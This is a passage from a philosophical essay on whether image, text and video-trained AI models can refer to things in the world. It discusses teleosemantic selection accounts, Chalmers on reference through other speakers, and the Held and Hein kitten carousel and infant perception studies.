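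A defender of the correlation view needs a reason to set the combined candidate aside, and Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) suggests one. Burge distinguishes perceiving an object from merely registering light by perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same despite large changes in the stimulation of the sensor. You see a plate as round from above and from the side, and a person walking away doesn't seem to shrink. Many different scenes could have produced the same pattern on the retina, and the visual system has to select one. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Burge holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

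Noë also used the plate example, but he credited the perceiver with a practical understanding of how the plate's appearance would change. Burge thinks this sort of theory requires too much of the perceiver. On his account, automatic processes inside the visual system produce perception, and the perceiver neither carries them out nor has access to the principles behind them.

But Burge does give activity a role. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he explains that biologists can describe how animals eat, mate and navigate without mentioning representation. The kinds of physical things in those descriptions are the likely candidates for what animals perceive. Animals eat food and avoid obstacles, but they don't eat or avoid their own retinal stimulation, which "tends to rule out" proximal stimulation as a category of what they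 perceive. These activities don't determine the specific content of a perception, which depends on what the perceiver can discriminate and on its perceptual constancies.

To decide whether a perception represents dogs or patterns, Burge relies partly on what animals do, such as eating and fleeing, and an image network has never done these things. A defender might answer that the constraint concerns activity earlier in evolution, so animals today have largely inherited their link to it, and that a network inherits a link from the people who took and captioned the pictures. Burge does not extend his view this way. He also isn't a correlation theorist, since he considers explanations in terms of information too unspecific to capture what makes a perception accurate. He thinks vision proper represents only a few attributes, such as shape and color, and that representing a teacup as a teacup takes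 further capacities. A network with perfect perceptual constancies might therefore still represent only the shapes of cups.

Schulte (2022) defends a version of the idea in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* for theories that, unlike Burge's, try to explain content in natural terms. Justin Garson objects in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that Schulte's account is at its core an older proposal of Dretske's, with an added restriction that Schulte never argues for.

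Contrastive training tends to give nearby vectors to pictures of dogs from many angles because their captions share a word, but this only groups the pictures by category. Size constancy would require a state that stays the same when a cup moves from one meter away to three, and changes when a bigger cup casts an image of the original size. Contrastive training rewards this only to the extent that captions mention size. A few dozen photographs could test for it. If a network passed, the pictures that produced the state would share a cup's real size and probably no simple property of the pixels. That would be a good reason to describe the state in terms of cups, but the state would still correlate perfectly with the long list of pixel arrays that produce it.

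### Several senses

Dogs also bark, and people write about them. In a hypothetical example, a state receives three signals: a dog-like look, a dog-like sound and a caption containing "dog". Each signal is present in 95% of scenes with a dog and 2% of scenes without one, and their errors are independent. Dogs appear in 10% of scenes. The state fires when at least two signals are present.

| | Dog | Dog-like look |
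|---|---|---|
| Probability of it when the state fires | 99% | 95% |
| Probability that the state fires when it is present | 99% | 84% |

The dog now correlates better with the state than the look does, in both directions. Roche and Sober's proof no longer applies to the look by itself, because the dog can affect the state by other routes. When a fox produces the look, the sound and the caption usually don't indicate a dog. This seems to me the best argument for training on several kinds of data, provided the model uses its images at all, which needs separate evidence.

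This does not fully solve the problem, however, because the candidate "at least two of the three signals" still has a probability of 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem of why a state should mean "dog" and not some complex function of everything between the dog and the state. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. The person who captioned a web photograph probably looked at it, so a husky that looks like a wolf in the picture may fool both the person and the network.

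Asymmetric dependence, which was meant to settle the matter without counting anything, rules out foxes as the meaning of the state but doesn't rule out a dog-like visual pattern. Developers could retrain a network so that fox pictures no longer set off the state but dog pictures still did. If dog pictures stopped setting it off, fox pictures presumably would too. But if all dogs grew feathers overnight, they would no longer set off the state, while the old dog-like pattern still would. If the pattern stopped setting it off, dogs would too. The link from dogs therefore depends on the link from the pattern, so Fodor's conditions give the pattern as the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this case for a creature that detects dogs by a single visual projection. It calls that assumption unrealistic, but the assumption is fairly close to the truth for a network whose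 only input is pixels.

The conditions fail in a different way when a system has more than one sense. If dogs can trigger the state by look or by sound, breaking either link leaves the other in place. There is then no single link on which all the others depend, so the conditions assign the state no meaning. The conditions are also hard to reconcile with direct interference, because a surgeon with an electrode, or a researcher who sets a network's internal values by hand, can produce the state whether or not dogs can.

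Fodor's account also leaves open why a state's response to foxes should depend on its response to dogs. For a network, the natural answer is that training made the state respond to dogs, and it also responds to foxes because they resemble dogs. Fodor's third condition rules out that answer because the answer appeals to history, whereas the selection view uses history to solve the pixel problem.

### Reference through other speakers

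Captions connect a network to dogs through the people who wrote them. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that such a connection can be enough for reference, as part of a wider argument that a system can think without senses or movement.

Chalmers begins with a being he calls a pure thinker, which has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It seems conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is some particular reason to think otherwise, and he considers several possible reasons. One is the strong enactive thesis that all thinking consists partly of processes involving motor action. He replies that the evidence favors a weaker thesis, that some thinking does. Arithmetic may require mental action, but it is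 hard to see why it should require the ability to move a limb. He describes his arguments as "far from conclusive".

Premise 2 of the argument from embodiment, however, concerns only physical things, such as cups, and not primes. Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker arguably couldn't have the concept of Barack Obama or of water, because having either concept requires a causal connection to the man or the substance. At most, it could think of "the person with such-and-such characteristics".

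Chalmers then supposes that the being acquires language. It receives sentences about Obama and begins to use his name. Obama is part of the cause of those sentences, so a chain of speakers connects the being's use of the name to him. Chalmers adds a version of a well-known thought experiment, in which a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup. Two physically identical beings, one on Earth and one on that planet, would refer to different liquids by "water", because different liquids caused their uses of the word.

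As with Napoleon, an enactivist can say that the chain of reference has to start with someone who perceived the thing. That is true, but it only requires that someone in the community perceived it, not that every member did. Philosophers still dispute whether a system needs some first-hand reference of its own before it can borrow any. Chalmers's case does not quite settle this, since he assumes a being that already thinks and does not argue that language models think.

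A being with language but no senses would only partly grasp "red" and "painful", much as a color-blind person might use color words correctly without fully grasping them. It would also only partly grasp walking or riding a bicycle, and arguably space. It couldn't look at a cup and think "that one". Image input might remove some of these limits, but Chalmers leaves open whether processing an image file counts as sensing when the system may not experience anything. Image input would not supply the concepts that depend on having a body.

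If Chalmers is right and a language model can think at all, a model trained only on text can already refer to cups. That is a difficulty for the view that pictures secure reference. Pictures would instead add to what the model understands about cups, and perhaps make its judgments about them more reliable.

### When image models and text models agree

Another argument compares models that learned separately. Suppose an image network gives these similarities between its vectors for three kinds of thing: dog and wolf 0.8, dog and cup 0.3, wolf and cup 0.1. A text network has vectors for the same three words, but the words are hidden and the vectors are labelled A, B and C. Their similarities are 0.7 for A and C, 0.3 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and B. The similarities alone are enough to match the words to the pictures, because only one of the six possible pairings puts both sets in the same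 order, with C as "dog", A as "wolf" and B as "cup".

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys experiments of this kind. In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language models without any image-caption pairs. With ten categories, they checked all 3,628,800 possible pairings, and the best one was correct for up to all ten categories. A method that does not need to check every pairing classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-category test correctly, against 10% by chance. Also in 2025, Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared satellite images of neighborhoods with a language model's descriptions of them. After they fitted a mapping between the image and text vectors, the median cosine similarity was about 0.60. Images alone explained about 63% of the variation in their poverty measure, and images and text together explained about 77%.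 So the images and text overlap, but only partly, because the text evidently added information that the images lacked.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues take such results as a sign that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, a claim they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their formal argument treats every observation as a one-to-one record of an event, with nothing lost, but a photograph of a cup usually leaves out the far side. Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained models share a structure, but take no position on whether the models are converging. They reject the Platonic reading, on which the shared structure represents reality at its most fundamental. The word "dragon" has a vector near "serpent" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons have vectors near pictures of serpents. These structures match even though dragons don't exist,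 so a match between two models is not enough to show that either refers to anything.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a stronger objection, against Bertrand Russell's view that all we know of the physical world is its structure. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has any structure you like if you can choose the relations. For example, if we call the first and second of three spoons "close", the first and third "less close", and the second and third "far apart", the spoons have the same structure as the dog, the wolf and the cup. So if we learn only that the world has some relations that match a network's geometry, we learn little more than how many things the world contains.

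Newman's objection applies to the step from a match between two models to a match with the world, not to the experiments. Standard similarity measures fixed the relations among the pictures and among the words before Schnaus and colleagues matched them, so finding the correct match among millions of pairings is not trivial. The usual reply to the objection is to count only real relations, such as physical resemblance or occurring together, and exclude those made up for the purpose.

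Ramidi and Scharp give a causal version of that reply. Dogs and leashes occur together and people see them together, so the words and the pictures occur together too. The shared geometry comes from this common source. This helps with the pixel problem, because a pattern of pixels can't explain why a network that has only read text ends up with similar relations. Whatever explains the relations in both the image and text networks must come earlier in the causal chain, but it needn't be the dogs themselves. People chose what to photograph and write about, and the common source that Ramidi and Scharp describe is the world as people experience it. The geometry would look the same if the models tracked human habits of noticing dogs. In the case of dragons, the models can only track human habits, because dragons don't exist.

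## The case that selection history matters more than images or bodies

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat. Its function is to pump, because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping, and the noise didn't help. According to the dominant theory of biological function, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait still exists. The selection view extends this idea to reference. A state in a network may occur about equally often with dogs and with dog-like pixels, so counting how often it occurs with each can't show which one it refers to. But it may still be possible to ask which of the two explains why training kept the state.

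### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. Information: the state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
2. Selection: evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped.

The standard example for this view is a group of neurons in the visual cortex that fire when there is an edge at a certain place in view. Their firing carries information about the edge, as smoke carries information about fire, but carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. On this view, the firing represents an edge because later stages of vision use it, for instance to find food, and evolution kept the neurons because they responded to edges. Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing of notched disks, makes people see the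 edges of a triangle that nobody drew. When the neurons fire at such an edge, they fail to perform their function, and so they misrepresent. A signal can have the function of representing something even if it is usually wrong. An animal that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about predators, but evolution can favor this because missing one predator may be fatal.

The information condition comes from the correlation view and doesn't require the perceiver to move. The selection condition provides something enactivists demand, a standard by which a state can be wrong. It also requires that something use the state and that things go better as a result. Unlike enactivism, the selection view doesn't require the standard to come from the system's own struggle to stay alive. It also offers less than enactivists want from a theory of meaning. Neurons can represent edges without understanding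 them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand, think or feel.

Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that even a model trained only on text can meet the information condition, because a chain of speakers connects it to the world, much as in Chalmers's example of Obama's name. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a term's history generally grounds what it refers to. This is a bigger problem for people who think the chain is enough by itself than for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also require the selection condition.

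Neither condition requires a sense organ or a limb, so a text-only model might meet both. Images and bodies are therefore not necessary for reference. They are not sufficient either, because a model with a camera and an arm might fail the selection condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière kept this conclusion in the version published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, but they had changed their treatment of particular cases between the 2023 text and a June 2025 revision.

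### Captions as a standard of success

In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions, does not achieve referential grounding. They granted that it meets the information condition, because people photographed real scenes and described them. They also granted that it has a modest kind of sensorimotor grounding, because it links words to pictures. But they saw no way for CLIP to acquire a function that concerns the world, because it is trained only to pair each picture with its own caption. Their 2025 revision makes the same argument but concludes only that it is "doubtful" whether a model like CLIP can refer.

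Comparing CLIP with a hungry fox helps the case. A fox that pounces on a rabbit-shaped stone stays hungry, so its success requires an actual rabbit. In CLIP's training, a picture captioned "dog" counts as a success if its vector matches the caption's, even if an artist made the picture on a computer and no dog was involved.

Training a network to match images with captions may already select for states that track dogs. Suppose 1,000 training pictures share a dog-like look, but 940 show dogs and 60 show plush toys. The people who took the pictures knew which were which and captioned them accordingly. A state that fires for all 1,000 contributes to 60 mismatches, so training will push the network toward whatever distinguishes the toys, such as seams or glass eyes. The visual pattern that activates the state therefore keeps changing during training, while the set of pictures captioned "dog"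 stays the same, and people mostly used that word for dogs. Dogs seem to explain why the state survived at least as well as any particular pattern of pixels does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves use an argument of this kind elsewhere, about Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal values encoded each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that these states have the function of carrying information about the board. Predicting moves by tracking the board position takes fewer resources than memorizing sequences of moves, because there are far more sequences than positions.

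Yet Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in the record. If the board can explain why it predicts moves well, dogs can presumably explain why CLIP matches images to captions well. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that Othello has exact rules and web captions do not, and they do expect prediction to select for such states only in limited domains. That answer makes the difference one of degree. Whether CLIP is grounded would then depend on what its states respond to and how the network uses them, which experiments can investigate, rather than on the form of the training task.

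Coelho Mollo and Millière also make two claims about the pixel problem that are in tension. In a footnote to the revision, they call worries about exactly which content a state has "misguided", once theories of content are seen as scientific explanations. But in a 2026 post about the article, they write that a model with pixel input needs the right learning history "to represent more than patterns in pixel space", which relies on the distinction between dogs and pixel patterns that the worries are about. If we should prefer the more useful explanation, it will sometimes be the one that mentions dogs, for example when a network correctly classifies dogs of a breed it has rarely encountered, seen from an unusual angle.

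Most current vision-language models contain a language model, and for these the theory gives a different result. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if developers leave the language model's weights unchanged and train only the part that connects it to an image network, the combined system inherits whatever reference the language model already had, and the images add only a sensorimotor link. However, they had already allowed in 2023 that multimodal models could refer to things if people trained them further on judgments of truthfulness. Unlike CLIP, a model that people have corrected for calling a blue cup red would then have a claim to refer to cups.

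### A recorded life

Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 text also has a thought experiment about much richer data. Millions of people have a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything they sense and every movement they make from birth. Engineers cut the recordings into clips of, say, five seconds and train a network, the S-model, to predict the next clip from the previous ones. Given the start of a recording, the S-model can continue it so well that nobody could distinguish the result from a recording of a real life.

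The S-model would have complete sensorimotor grounding. For example, it would connect the word "football" with the look of the pitch, the sound of a kick and the leg movements of kicking. But it would never have kicked a ball, and its training would resemble a language model's, with clips in place of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that complete sensorimotor grounding doesn't imply referential grounding.

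Coelho Mollo and Millière meant the S-model as a counterweight to the octopus test, a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In that test, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, though it has never encountered the coconuts that the islanders write about. Many readers feel that its messages mean nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the S-model to challenge the view that this is because the octopus lacks pictures and sounds, since the S-model has plenty of both and still only continues a record. They grant that recordings seem closer to the world than text does, because recordings contain far more information about how things are arranged and how human actions change them. But they regard this as a difference of degree.

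A video-trained model receives the kind of visual data in the S-model's recordings, sometimes with sound, but usually no touch or motor signals. The S-model even receives the movement commands that Pezzulo and colleagues found missing from passive learning, although the commands are someone else's. If complete recordings would not be enough for reference, adding more channels to video will not be enough either.

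The thought experiment is weaker as evidence that the S-model *fails* to refer. Suppose someone puts a cup behind a box, leaves the room and comes back an hour later to reach for it. What the hand feels next depends on whether the cup is still there, which the current view doesn't show. A network that keeps track of the hidden cup will predict the next clip better than one that doesn't, so training should favor a state that carries information about the cup. This is the Othello argument applied to better data. Experiments are needed to determine whether real video-trained models have states that track hidden objects. The 2025 revision leaves out the recorded-life case but keeps the distinction between sensorimotor and referential grounding, and it develops the argument from prediction at greater length.

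### Training for true answers

The third case is a text-only chatbot that its developers have fine-tuned, or trained further after it learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher. Other methods skip the reward model and directly make the preferred answers more probable.

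Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from the ultimate functions that its predictions serve. If the people who compare a model's answers during fine-tuning prefer true ones, internal states that carry information about the world help the model succeed, and fine-tuning keeps them for that reason. An untrue answer then fails by a standard that concerns the world, not just text. The model may still make many mistakes, since a state can have a function and often fail to perform it. They conclude that a chatbot that has never processed an image may refer to dogs, while CLIP, which was trained on images, may not.

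They also answer an objection from the philosopher Grindrod, who finds it odd that a marginal adjustment at the end of training should determine whether there is meaning, when models are already impressive without that adjustment. They reply that being impressive is separate from having reference. Some very simple animals have states that refer, and a complicated system might produce impressive output without having any such states.

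That is a fair reply, but it leaves a more serious difficulty. Fine-tuning rewards what raters *accept*. A common reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores are supposed to satisfy

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

According to an old myth, window glass is a liquid that slowly flows downward. If 80% of raters prefer an answer that repeats the myth to one that correctly denies it, the scores that best fit their choices put the true answer about 1.39 below the false one, since log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Training on these scores then makes the chatbot more likely to repeat the myth. Over many questions, training always rewards the chatbot for matching what raters believe, so it rewards true answers only where raters know the truth.

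Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this in their illustration by imagining judges who rank answers solely by how much truth they contain. Real raters can come close to that when they can check the answers. If a picture shows a blue cup and the model calls it red, the raters can look, and the cup's color explains why they reject the answer. On questions they can't check, their beliefs explain more of their judgments than the facts do. So fine-tuning on human judgments probably selects for truth in some areas and for plausibility in others.

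This may matter less for reference than for reliability. A person who learned the glass myth at school is wrong about glass but still talking about it. The same could be true of a chatbot, but then its word "glass" seems to refer to glass because of the chain of speakers, and fine-tuning has contributed little.

The difficulty also makes the chatbot more like CLIP. A rater's choice stands between the facts and the chatbot's training, much as a caption stands between the dog and CLIP's training. Although developers tell raters to prefer true answers and nobody gave that instruction to the people who captioned pictures on the web, most of those people were trying to describe what was in the picture. It is hard to see why training on ratings should secure reference if training on captions does not.

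Success at a physical task depends less on anyone's opinion. If a robot's gripper closes on air, it has missed the cup, whatever the people watching believe. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that attaching a robot to a language model is enough to ground the model's words. In the SayCan project, a language model split requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a separate controller carried them out. Nobody retrained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words referred to.

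Coelho Mollo and Millière take a different view of vision-language-action models. In their 2026 post, they write that training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because the states help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way". This is true of a robot that learns from its own attempts. But a model that copies recorded operators is judged directly by how closely its movements match theirs, and dropping a cup counts as an error only because the operators mostly didn't drop it. The recordings then play the same role in training as captions, though they record people succeeding at something.

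### Whose standard it is

Many critics think that all these standards belong to people rather than to the AI system. In a comment on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that meaning comes from outside the system, through the people who write the training text, choose the targets and interpret the output. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, compares a language model to a PID controller, a common device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. It adjusts the heat according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. As with a language model, engineers tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behavior, and people judge the success. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

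The output could still have meaning even if the standards are borrowed. Wheeler (2025), in *Design Intention and Derivative Reference in Large Language Models*, argues that a language model's sentences can be true or false because of the intentions behind its design. Critics could accept this, since it makes the reference derivative.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that depending on people for the origin of a meaning is different from depending on them to interpret it. If ants happen to trace the word "dog" in the sand, it means something only when a person reads it. A state produced by training has a history that explains why it is there, and that history would be the same if nobody ever read the output.

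Dog breeding is a useful comparison because breeders kept the pointers that froze when they found a game bird, and hunters set the standard of success. Yet nobody concludes that a pointer's perceptions are about nothing until a hunter interprets them. An enactivist can reply that the pointer is alive and that its ancestors hunted for themselves long before anyone bred them. That is right, so the example shows that selection by outsiders can shape an existing function, not that it can create one where none existed. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a longer chain, in which an algorithm optimized the language model, a person optimized the algorithm, and evolution optimized the person. The post also says that a theory of meaning need not require purposes to trace back to evolution in this way.

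The oven controller is harder to dismiss. An engineer chose its temperature signal because the signal carries information about temperature and makes the oven work, so it seems to meet both conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that design choices can count as selection, at least as much for AI systems as for other artifacts. They could accept that the controller has a state about temperature, because they don't think this requires a mind. But then reference requires very little, and showing that a chatbot has it is a smaller achievement than it first appeared.

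Enactivists can also question what "helped" means in the selection condition. In the 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that carrying the information must have helped the *system* to persist or reproduce, but their account of fine-tuning is about *states* that persist inside a network. Edges matter to an animal because it might walk off one, whereas a network loses nothing when training changes its weights. Their position is consistent, because the theory of functions they rely on lets learning within an individual create functions. But "helped" must then mean helped by the measure used in training, which people chose.

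Making reference depend on history also means that two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer to anything, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Suppose the random weights of an untrained network happened to match those of a trained chatbot exactly. On their view, the untrained network's states would refer to nothing because it has no history, although a little training would soon begin to give them functions. Until then, it would still answer every question as the chatbot does. If both were connected to a shopping account and asked for a cup, they would order the same one. They would also do the same damage if given a harmful request, which is another reason to doubt that a machine must have reference to be dangerous.

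## Whether animals and people can perceive without acting

The experiment enactivists most often cite is a 1963 study in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein compared kittens that walked past a striped wall with kittens that rode past it. It bears on the claim that a creature must act to develop perception. Most of the evidence on the stronger claim that action is part of perception, and on the milder claim that acting improves it, comes from studies of people.

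### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens, each pair from a different litter, and housed them in darkness with their mothers. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lighted cylinder with vertical stripes on its walls. The active kitten wore a harness attached to an arm that turned about a central post. It could walk around the post in either direction, move toward or away from it, turn, and crouch or stretch. The passive kitten sat in a basket on the other side of the post, and a mechanical linkage gave it the same movements. It could move its legs, but this did not move the basket. Both kittens could move their heads, and neither could see its own paws.

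Training lasted until the active kitten passed a simple test, which usually took about 33 hours (11 sessions) and never more than 63 hours (21 sessions). Held and Hein then compared the two kittens. Later accounts often report a longer training period. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) gives eight weeks and the teaching summary *Hard-to-Find Classics 10* gives six, but 63 hours at three hours a day is only three weeks.

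The kittens took three tests. In the first, which had also determined when training ended, an experimenter carried the kitten down toward the edge of a table to see whether it would stretch out its paws before reaching it. In the second, the experimenter moved a hand quickly toward the kitten's face to see whether it would blink. The third was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a long drop beneath it on the other. The kitten started on a bridge between the two sides and could step off either way.

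The active kittens stretched out their paws and blinked, and the passive kittens did neither. On the cliff, each kitten stepped off 12 times. The active kittens chose the shallow side all 120 times, while the passive kittens chose it 64 times out of 120, close to the roughly 60 expected by chance. The passive kittens' eyes and limbs seemed to work normally. Before training, every kitten had followed a moving hand with its eyes and lifted its paws onto a table when it felt the edge, and its pupils had reacted to light.

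Held and Hein then gave the passive kittens from eight of the pairs 48 hours of free movement in a lighted room. When they tested these kittens again, all of them stretched out their paws normally and chose the shallow side. This fast recovery may mean that the kittens could already see depth and only had to connect it with their movements. But the active kittens had needed about as many hours of light, so the passive kittens may have learned to see depth during those two days.

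### What the tests measured

Each test requires the kitten to respond to what it sees by moving. A kitten could fail because it doesn't see depth, or because it sees depth but hasn't learned which movements suit it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that the second explanation is just as conceivable. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) explains that Prinz thought the two groups might have had exactly the same visual experience, with the passive kittens lacking only the mapping from that experience to muscle commands.

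In a 1970 follow-up, Hein, Held and a colleague used a single kitten for both roles. The kitten saw with one eye only while it moved itself, and with the other only while the apparatus carried it. It passed the paw test and the cliff test with the first eye and failed both with the second, so the failures evidently weren't caused by faulty legs or a general reluctance to use them. But this doesn't decide between the two explanations, because the kitten might not have perceived depth with the second eye, or it might have perceived depth but been unable to use it to guide its legs.

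In another of their experiments, kittens that grew up unable to see their own paws stretched them out toward an approaching surface but could not aim them accurately. They still used sight to guide their walking, so they presumably saw where things were and seem to have lacked only a connection between seeing and reaching. Widmer, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, interpret the whole series of experiments as showing that the kittens failed to use vision to guide movement, but only the specific movement that the experimenters had separated from sight.

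Research on human infants by the psychologist Karen Adolph raises a similar doubt about the cliff test. She found that infants who have learned to avoid a risky drop when crawling do not automatically avoid it once they begin to walk. They can presumably still see the drop, but they have not yet learned the risk it poses when they walk.

Animals can also guide their movements by sight before they see well. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021) kept kittens in total darkness for their first six weeks. Within a day of coming into the light, the kittens followed moving objects and struck at them. But when stepping down onto a platform, they at first groped for it with their paws and whiskers, and needed one to five days to find it by sight. Their visual acuity took about three months to reach normal.

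In the carousel experiment, kittens that were carried around for a few dozen hours did not learn to guide their movements by sight. The experiment doesn't show that they failed to see depth, although enactivists usually cite it for that claim.

### Kittens with something to watch

Several laboratories failed to repeat Held's results with adults, and the kitten study was particularly hard to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues proposed that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. They kept kittens from walking, as before, but let some watch toy cars race around a track. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads and closed a switch. Both groups distinguished the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

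The go-cart kittens don't support the case for passive learning, because they controlled their own travel. The kittens that watched the cars are better evidence for it. Bermejo and colleagues reply that those kittens moved their heads very often. When a head moves sideways, near things shift across the view more than far things do, so the kittens could have discovered depth through their own small movements. Froese and Ortiz-Garin make the same argument and include eye movements as well.

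This objection is reasonable, but Held and Hein's passive kittens could also move their heads and still failed the cliff test, so being able to move the head is not enough. An enactivist would have to say that the kittens needed to look around attentively, while Walk thought they needed to pay attention. It is hard to see how an experiment on a waking kitten could distinguish these explanations. On either one, a kitten needs much less activity to pass the test than the original study suggested.

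Attention is also hard to control in people. Bermejo and colleagues describe a study in which two of them trained blindfolded volunteers to reach for a sound. In the passive group, an experimenter moved the volunteers' arms with a sling. This group's results varied widely, and so did their attention. One volunteer said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, and another that he had followed every movement of his arm closely, a difference the experimenters could not have seen by watching.

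Passive rides may also harm later learning. In another of the 1970 experiments, kittens that switched from the passive to the active role needed more hours to learn the paw response than kittens that had always walked. They may have learned during the rides that what they saw did not depend on how they moved their legs.

Research on mice suggests that some visual responses develop only when an animal's movements change what it sees. When a mouse runs through a virtual corridor and the scene suddenly freezes, some neurons in its visual cortex respond to the mismatch between its running and the view. Widmer and colleagues report that this response is absent in mice that have grown up without any link between their movements and what they see, and that it appears after they first experience the normal link. In their own experiment, they removed a receptor in the visual cortex that is important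 for learning. The response was weaker if they did this before the mouse had seen anything, but normal if they did it in adults.

*Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* (2021) disputes what these neurons do. About 13% of the recorded neurons met the usual criteria for mismatch neurons while mice merely watched moving stripes that sometimes stopped. The neurons' preferences for certain orientations and slow speeds, amplified by running, could explain their responses. In people, however, *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (2026) found much larger brain responses when the scene froze during a person's own movement than when the same freeze occurred in a replay. A general increase in brain responses during movement did not explain the difference.

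If the mismatch interpretation is right, it supports only the limited developmental claim that an animal whose movements never changed its view had no chance to learn how they would change it. A kitten, a mouse or a video-trained model could still see a great deal without being able to tell which changes it had caused.

### Infants and people born without arms

Infants younger than about five months cannot crawl and are poor at reaching, so studying them can help show whether perceiving objects depends on having moved among them or handled them. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987), in *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants*, tested 32 infants aged about 16 weeks. Each infant saw a black rod with its middle hidden behind a block. When the infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short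 pieces with a gap between them. Infants look longer at what is new to them, so one who had perceived a single rod behind the block should look longer at the two pieces.

Earlier studies had shown that infants of this age perceive a single rod if it moves behind the block, but not if it stays still. Kellman and colleagues wanted to know whether the infants were responding to the rod's real motion or to the motion of its image. An experimenter moved each infant's chair from side to side. For half of the infants, the rod stayed still, so its image moved because they did. For the other half, a hidden bar moved the rod along with the chair, so the rod moved but its image stayed almost still.

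| | Rod still, infant moved | Rod and infant moved together |
|---|---|---|
| Average look while getting used to the rod | 5.8 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Infants who looked longer at the two pieces | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Infants generally look longer at moving things, so the first row suggests that they could tell when the rod was really moving. The second row suggests that they used this real motion to perceive one connected object. Someone else was moving the infants, so their brains had no copy of a command for that movement to compare with the view. Kellman and colleagues think the infants probably relied on visual information about their own motion, which a film also provides, though the balance organs in the inner ear may have contributed information that a film does not provide.

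Enactivists can answer that the infants were still active. The seat prevented large head movements, but the infants could move their eyes and make small head movements, as they had for four months. Kellman and colleagues accept that infants could conceivably learn to interpret motion in that time, but think this learning would require considerable built-in ability. The result therefore counts against the view that infants must crawl or handle things to perceive objects, but leaves open whether they must have looked around.

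Moving oneself clearly helps with some later abilities. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, when an adult carries an infant forward, the infant may see the scene flow in any direction, depending on how the adult is holding the infant and where the infant is looking. Many carried infants look at nothing in particular. A crawling infant mostly looks straight ahead, so forward movement regularly goes with the same pattern of flow. *Effects of Matched and Mismatched Visual Flow and Gait Speeds* notes that brain responses to visual flow are more adult-like in infants with at least three weeks of crawling experience than in infants who haven't crawled. Part of the benefit of crawling may thus be more regular visual data. Footage from a camera on a toddler's head, which researchers have used to train a model, would preserve much of that regularity.

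According to motor simulation theories, even watching someone involves a kind of action, because you recognize what their hands are doing by unconsciously imitating the movement in your own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 with people born with absent or severely shortened arms, who can't imitate hand movements. Across eight experiments, the participants perceived, predicted and remembered such movements as efficiently as other people did. They also made the same error of seeing a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports that two people with facial paralysis from birth also recognized facial expressions efficiently.

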